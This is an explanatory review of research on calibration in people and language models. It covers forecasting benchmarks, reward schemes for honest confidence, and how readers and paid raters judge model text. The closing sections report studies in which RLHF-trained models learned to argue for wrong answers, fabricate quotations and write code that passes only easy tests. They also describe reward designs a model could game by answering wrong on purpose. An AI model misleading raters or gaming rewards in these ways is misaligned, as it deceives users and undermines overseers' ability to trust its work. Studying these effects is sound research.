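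Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. Wen and colleagues treat this as random guessing, but the model may already have had some ability to predict results. It judged each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. Somebody who tossed a coin each time would score 25 per cent on average. If the model's two answers conflicted on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65 per cent of the others.

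The comparison with people used only 45 pairs, all about language models. The system was right on 29 and a majority vote of five researchers on 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. On another 33 pairs, which involved unpublished ideas and so rule out leaked answers, the system was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well 8 per cent of the time.

The large test is better evidence, provided that the system didn't rely on shortcuts. Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a system could do well by always choosing the newer idea. But this system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other possible cues, such as how specialised an idea is, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81 per cent when the cue pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it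 pointed to the loser. The system probably used some of these cues, or something related to them, but it could often choose correctly without them.

Models can also predict roughly how well a method will score. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. GPT-5's average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average score. Knowing what scores are typical for each kind of test would account for some of this improvement.

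### Will a published study replicate?

Many published psychology findings fail when other researchers repeat the experiment, and people with no training in the field can partly predict which ones. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, found that laypeople were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. In an earlier version, summarised in Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, 233 people judged 27 well-known findings.

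The first figure comes closer to measuring a sense of truth, because people had little to go on except whether the finding seemed plausible. Plausibility is a reasonable guide here, since the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. The rise to 67 per cent instead shows that people can use statistical evidence when somebody explains it. Researchers have built statistical models that can also use such evidence, predicting replication from objective features of a study.

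Researchers have also bet on replications in prediction markets, where the price of a contract can be read as the probability that a study will replicate. Prices have usually been higher for the studies that later replicated. Traders can combine the plausibility of a finding with its sample size, the strength of its evidence and what they have heard about the field, so an accurate price doesn't show which of these they relied on.

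The evidence on language models is much weaker. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models play the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated and five of which had not. They then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model had an F1 score of 77 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged studies that were flagged correctly with the share of target studies that were found, so the score depends on whether the target is the studies that replicated or those that failed. Predicting that all 14 would replicate would score 78 per cent on the first target, and predicting that all 14 would fail would score 53 per cent on the second. The models may also have read about the outcomes, because other researchers had already repeated all the studies.

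### Events still to come

Neither people nor models can remember an event that hasn't happened, so asking them to forecast is the best protection against leaked answers. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

The latest evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments between AI systems, called bots, and ten people with excellent records, called Pros. The questions cover subjects such as elections, car sales and the price of petrol. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares them with the Pros' combined forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

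100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these average scores:

| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
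| Bots' score | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Difference in probability | −11% | −9% | −16% | −18% | −1% | −0.3% |

The two teams may still differ, because the summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies that the true difference could be about six points in either direction. The best individuals are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

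ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms. Software generates the rest from data series; an example is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

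Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, and have not competed since, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. At Metaculus, Pros and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the Pros can discuss them, so its results are better evidence that the gap has nearly closed.

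Models can also do well by copying market prices. In one of ForecastBench's rankings, models see a recent market price for the questions taken from prediction platforms. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Dominus (2026) analysed the rankings in August 2026 and found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. A good score on these questions may show little more than reliance on the market price. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though bots can still look up prices elsewhere.

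Base rates help too. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved as "no". Somebody who knew only this, and always gave "yes" a 33 per cent chance, would have a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. More specific base rates help more. For example, a forecaster who looks up how often swimming records fall can give a good answer about a particular record without knowing anything about the swimmer. This is a legitimate method that skilled forecasters use, but it means their scores reflect research as well as judgement.

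Some researchers test systems on questions whose answers are already known, because this is faster than waiting for events to happen. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used such questions to argue that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters, several months before ForecastBench's rankings showed AI systems matching them. A system's web search may return a page written after the event, so these results are less convincing than forecasts made in advance.

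A model can match people's scores without being equally well calibrated, because the scores also measure other things. Human crowds are well calibrated on the whole. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million questions from four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Wu and colleagues found that their six models were substantially overconfident when forecasting scientific advances, but none was a specialised forecasting system.

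In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. It is less clear how well either kind handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different result.

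## How is calibration learned?

To become calibrated, people and models both need to find out how their predictions turned out, as a forecaster who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning does on election night. This feedback also has to come in a form they can learn from.

### When experience makes people trustworthy

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out two conditions for trusting somebody's intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen. Second, the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Stock traders don't meet the first, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already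 reflect it. Kahneman and Klein largely agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgement and Klein had studied its successes.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them and made his predictions come true.

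Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict rain. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow soon learns whether it rained, and can make hundreds of such forecasts a year. Forecasters are less successful with hail, perhaps because it is rarer, so they get less practice. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is patchy like this. Auditors who are good at checking accounts, for example, may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

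These conditions are needed for accuracy, but calibration requires less. A trader who can't predict whether shares will rise or fall could still be calibrated by saying "50 per cent" every time. People often remain overconfident even when they have evidence that their predictions are poor. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein argue that this happens because confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together rather than on how good the information is.

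### Can training help?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people practice at stating probabilities. In the first experiment, participants made 200 judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Their judgements improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern of results.

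Such quick learning suggests that people mostly learned a simple correction. Suppose Ben takes a hard quiz and finds that he is right only 65 per cent of the time when he feels 80 per cent sure. He can fix this at once by saying "65 per cent" whenever he feels that sure. But on an easier quiz, he may be right 80 per cent of the time when he feels 80 per cent sure, and the correction would then make him underconfident by 15 points. This could explain why training helps on some new tasks and not on others. The correction also wouldn't help Ben tell his right answers from his wrong ones.

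Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's own performance with feedback about the subject matter. Feedback on performance reduced overconfidence.

Another approach is to have people consider why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. They asked participants to list reasons for and against both possible answers before choosing one and stating their confidence. This exercise moderately reduced overconfidence. It requires no feedback, so people can also use it on questions whose answers they will never learn.

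The best evidence that the effects of training last comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, update their forecasts as evidence arrived and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between being calibrated and being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

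Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained forecasters'. Removing ten points of overconfidence would improve Judge B's score in the example at the start by about 6 per cent, from 0.17 to 0.16. The training may have worked in a different way from removing overconfidence, since looking up how often similar events happen can improve both calibration and discrimination. Chang and colleagues couldn't say which parts of the training were responsible.

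The benefit carried over to new questions for months, which is impressive for an hour's training. But all the questions were about politics and economics, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained forecasters also became better calibrated about other subjects, such as trivia. The volunteers were also unusually motivated and well educated. In the experiment's last two years, two thirds said they had completed some form of graduate education.

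### Why a Brier reward makes honesty the best policy

A base model learns under conditions that may be better than a weather forecaster's, because text is full of regularities and training corrects the model immediately after each prediction. As in the example of Argentina's capital, these corrections push the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies, so good calibration is a natural result.

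Developers often use a different method, reinforcement learning, in post-training. The model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Whether this training encourages the model to report its confidence honestly depends on the reward.

Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and reports a confidence of q. The Brier penalty for one answer is (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. By the same algebra as for the three judges, the expected penalty is

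p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60 per cent, the penalties are:

| Report | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | **0.24** |
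| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If a model is rewarded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence it reports. Expressing doubt therefore doesn't raise its reward, just as saying "I don't know" doesn't raise its score on an ordinary test.

A Brier penalty alone would have a different flaw. A model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the two:

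reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty

If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance honestly.

Some penalties that favour honest reports would not work here, because a model could expect a higher reward for being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 50 per cent chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence.

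### How training on preferences makes models sound surer

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained an early and well-known sign that post-training can harm calibration. It plotted the model's confidence against the share of answers that were right. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal on such a plot, and GPT-4 was close to the diagonal before post-training but further from it afterwards. OpenAI had used human preferences to train the model, and researchers later found the same problem in other models trained this way.

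Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a likely cause of models' inflated stated confidence. Developers usually can't ask people to grade every answer, so they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Leng and colleagues took answers to a wide range of questions and added a random confidence rating to each, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had a high confidence rating, even if people had rejected that answer. A model trained on these scores can therefore score higher by always claiming to be sure, without getting more answers right. Leng and colleagues also compared two models with versions of them trained on preferences, and the preference-trained versions gave mostly high confidence ratings.

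They tried two repairs, neither of which required knowing the right answers. One was to retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people liked and low confidence on answers that people rejected. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without its confidence rating, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average score is 2. With full confidence, the adjusted reward is 4 for an answer that scores 3 and 0 for an answer that scores 1. With no confidence, it is 2 for both.

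Both repairs led to lower calibration error than ordinary preference training for two models on six sets of questions, whether the models answered immediately or reasoned first. For example, retraining the reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

But the adjusted reward encourages exaggeration, like the quiz score described earlier. A model that expects an answer to score even slightly above average earns the most reward by claiming full confidence. The retrained reward model learns only that confidence should be high on good answers and low on bad ones, and gets no examples where 60 per cent would be right. Both fixes also treat the answers people prefer as correct.

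Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied token probabilities rather than stated confidence. If 70 people in 100 prefer one answer to another, preference training tends to make the model favour that answer by much more than 70 to 30. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

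To reduce calibration error, Xiao and colleagues trained four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The error fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent on new questions from the same sources, and from 9–13 per cent to 2–7 per cent on a separate set of science questions. Both test sets were also multiple-choice, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement extends to questions without answer options.

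A simple correction like Ben's may be enough to fix much of this damage. Xiao and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities less extreme. On the separate science questions, temperature scaling did about as well as the new training for one model, better for another, and much worse for the remaining two.

Xiao and colleagues also found that a model trained only for low calibration error became something like Judge A, who says 50 per cent to everything. Its calibration error was almost zero, but it answered only 25 per cent of the four-option questions correctly, no better than guessing.

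### Rewarding models for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues used their combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had often removed one or both of the two needed to answer it. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and advanced science.

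| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have rated every answer as almost certain to be right, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100 per cent in both tests. Its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones in either test, with an AUROC of 0.50 in each. With the combined reward, the AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets.

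The combined reward also improved calibration on new subjects, but an error of 0.21 is still large. One reason may be that the model learned to detect missing paragraphs, which helps on HotpotQA but not on trivia questions that come without paragraphs. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics. Its calibration error on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after training for correctness alone.

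Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence also improved calibration, much as listing reasons for and against an answer helped people, but it had less effect than the reward. In the model trained only for correctness, the analysis reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets. The model trained with the combined reward had errors of 0.09 and 0.26 even when told to skip the analysis.

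### Matching confidence to consistency

A model that gives the same answer in seven out of ten attempts could reasonably say it is 70 per cent confident. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this agreement between confidence and consistency faithful calibration. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they make it their main target, though they also reward accuracy.

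Their method adds a second judgement. The model writes an answer with a confidence for each sentence, then predicts what share of those confidences will match its consistency. If the answer's confidences match better than average, training strengthens that part of the reward by a factor of

1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

A perfect prediction doubles it. A prediction of 90 per cent when the actual share is 50 per cent multiplies it by 1.84. The model therefore gains most when its answers are faithful and it correctly predicts how faithful they are.

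Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions about mostly obscure facts, then tested them on ten sets of questions covering subjects such as science and mathematics. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on the kind of question it had trained on from 0.53 to 0.75, but lowered its average across all ten sets from 0.54 to 0.51. With the added feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on every set. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the added feedback. Training on other kinds of question worked nearly as well.

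This method transfers more broadly to new subjects than the others do, but faithfulness is easier to achieve than accuracy. A model that always answers that camels store water in their humps, and always claims to be certain, is perfectly faithful even though its answer is false. Liu and colleagues also measured how well the models' consistency predicted whether they were right. For Llama, the Brier score was worse with the added feedback than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.26 against 0.20), although accuracy was almost the same. For Qwen, it was better (0.19 against 0.26).

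Liu and colleagues also wanted the models to express doubt in words such as "probably", so they had another model rewrite the answers using phrases that matched the numbers. This worked well, but it doesn't show that a model trained to give numbers will choose suitable words by itself.

### Does the skill survive a new way of asking?

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested whether calibration training transfers to new subjects and to a new way of asking. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question several times, recorded how often it gave its most common answer, and worked out how often answers that consistent were right. For example, if the model gave an answer eight times in ten, and such answers were right 60 per cent of the time, they trained it to give that answer with about 60 per cent confidence.

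| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects used in training** | | | | |
| College-level multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| **New subjects** | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

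The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from changes in its confidence. It became better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every new subject, though the gain in law was not statistically reliable. Calibration improved in medicine and law but seemed to get worse on TruthfulQA. The model may have overcorrected there. It had been extremely overconfident on the training questions and learned to lower its confidence sharply, but on TruthfulQA its confidence started only about ten points off.

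Steyvers and colleagues also showed the model two questions and asked which it was more likely to get right. Training the model to rate single answers did not reliably help it with this task, although a person who can say "90 per cent" for one question and "60 per cent" for another should find the comparison easy. Training it to compare questions did not help it rate single answers either. Training on both tasks together improved its performance on both, and its calibration errors on the three new subjects were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also gave better ratings after training on both tasks, but it was no better at comparing questions than after training on comparisons alone.

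People's calibration also depends on how they are asked, as the earlier comparison of choosing an answer with giving a range showed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training also carried over to some tasks and not others, as it did in these models. The clearest difference is in the amount of practice. People learned nearly all they were going to learn from feedback on their first 200 judgements, while these methods used thousands of questions. But the people already knew what a probability was for and had a lifetime's experience of finding out that they were sometimes wrong.

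## How well do people judge text that a model wrote?

Before language models, polished prose took education and effort, so it was a reasonable, if unreliable, sign that the writer knew the subject. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can now produce such prose with almost no effort, whether or not it is true. A model writes an invented birthday as smoothly as one it has learned. Ease of reading is therefore poor evidence that a model's text is true, although people treat it as evidence.

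Readers don't seem to make up for this by finding better clues. Zhang and colleagues showed 81 people accurate summaries and fluent fabrications. Without help, the readers gave the fabrications an average score of 6.28 and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) for the trivia. They then had the model explain each answer. The 122 participants read the explanations,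 without seeing the model's probabilities, and estimated the chance that the model was right.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers' confidence did. These are the AUROCs:

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

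Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did. Readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an expected calibration error of about 0.29. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report a calibration error of 0.115 for GPT-3.5 itself on questions from the same collection. This suggests a gap of roughly 0.18, though the two sets of questions may not have been identical.

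Readers mostly trusted the answers to the multiple-choice questions too much, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. To cover every level of confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent. A reader who knew from everyday use that chatbots are usually right would therefore look overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, because trusting every answer too much doesn't change the AUROC.

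Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. After seeing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they chose the same answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, theirs was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's 39 per cent. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better calibrated than the rest, and any advantage they had in telling right answers from wrong ones was too small to be reliable.

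### Longer explanations and franker ones

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to express different levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 participants were least confident in answers that came with "I am not sure".

Readers also trusted longer explanations more. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had assigned the expressions of doubt without regard to the model's real confidence.

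Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched that confidence. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those where the wording and the confidence happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings for all three models. The benefit might be larger in practice, since these participants had also seen many misleading expressions of confidence and had little reason to rely on them.

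Better calibration didn't lead to better answers, though. A reader who learns that the model is unsure still has to find the right answer elsewhere, and these participants mostly couldn't. Expressions of doubt may be more useful to people who can look things up. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy.

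### Labels, warnings and sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence. Each of the 5,151 participants, all American users of AI, saw one answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers in the design were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or a list of sources.

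Participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63 on a five-point scale of accuracy. If the ratings followed bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.55. Signs of high confidence raised the ratings from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did.

These signs had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so they can improve readers' judgement only if the chatbot's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right. Even then, the gain might be small. If every right answer had a sign of high confidence and every wrong one a sign of low confidence, the two effects would add up to a difference of about 0.3 points, and the AUROC would rise only to about 0.59. However, each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the signs were reliable.

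Users also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, which would give that user a reason not to check it.

Zhang and colleagues had much more success with a display that showed readers how much evidence supported a text. Readers who saw it scored accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than fabrications. However, the researchers had set the display by hand, so it was always correct. The software they had designed to produce it was barely better than chance at detecting errors in 200 real answers (AUROC 0.535).

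More detailed signals of uncertainty aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations that an answer asserts made people less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they thought the answer had already been checked. In another study, which Warren and colleagues review, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

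General warnings that AI makes mistakes seem to have little effect on how people judge individual texts. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which such warnings reduced people's trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles.

Readers can use the sources an AI cites to check its answer. In a study that Warren and colleagues summarise, people who checked the sources were better at recognising when they could rely on the AI, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. But people often don't open the links, and some links lead to pages that don't exist or don't support the claim.

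People may struggle to judge a translation even when they can see the original. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people translations next to the original text. Some translations were easy to read, while others kept more of the original's content. For simple stories, people rated the faithful translations higher, so they weren't judging only by ease of reading. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the ratings didn't reliably differ. Readers may have missed what the easier versions left out, or thought that readability made up for it.

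Readers might learn from experience to discount smooth writing, but the evidence is about how they judge who wrote a text, not whether it is true. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people found AI texts easier to read than human ones, yet assumed that a human had written the easier text in each pair. Feedback partly corrected this mistake. Feedback might also help readers judge truth, since people in Unkelbach's experiments learned from it to treat ease as a sign of falsehood when easier statements tended to be false.

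### Paid raters miss confident mistakes

Developers pay people to rate models' answers and use the ratings to compare and train models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether such raters notice factual errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, then compared the errors that raters reported with the errors that the researchers found in a smaller sample. The table excludes answers in which the model declined the request.

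| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters got the order backwards, reporting the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind and were hoping for a particular result, so their error rates are uncertain. But the rates the raters reported are so much lower that the raters must have missed many of the errors in the authoritative answers.

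When a separate group rated the overall quality of answers, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious.

### Does training reward misleading answers?

If raters miss mistakes, training on their ratings can reward a model for hiding them. Suppose raters approve every right answer, and every wrong answer whose mistake they miss:

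approval = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × share of mistakes missed

If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and raters approve all of its correct answers but miss half of its mistakes, they will approve 85 per cent of its answers. Raising the model's accuracy to 82 per cent would increase approval to 91 per cent, but so would writing in a way that makes raters miss 70 per cent of its mistakes. Both changes raise the ratings equally, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn. If the model learns to hide mistakes, the next round of ratings will be less accurate, which could make the problem worse.

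Good evidence supports the first step, that ratings favour assured answers. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, described above, reward models gave the same answer a higher score when its stated confidence was high. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its rated quality, though this could be because good answers sound assertive.

The evidence that training on ratings then makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on ratings, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers had the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so they had an interest in the comparison. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible reason for overconfident explanations. Once a model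 has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on people's ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at judging its answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

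| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate than before, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The first model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including false quotations. The second was rewarded for passing two easy tests, used in place of a human rater. It wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs.

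Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training received extracts so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from them. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

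Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after correcting these faults and switching to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, so access to the stories made a large difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether people would also have become worse at spotting the corrected model's remaining mistakes.

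Wen and colleagues' human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing. But neither the model nor its reward model could check the facts, so the results are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training. Wen defended leaving out the stories, arguing that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. The setup may still resemble tasks that are too difficult for raters to check, where they also have to rely mostly on plausibility.

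Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The idea that the problem grows with each round of ratings is still an inference, because none of these experiments trained a second model on the judgements of people the first had misled.

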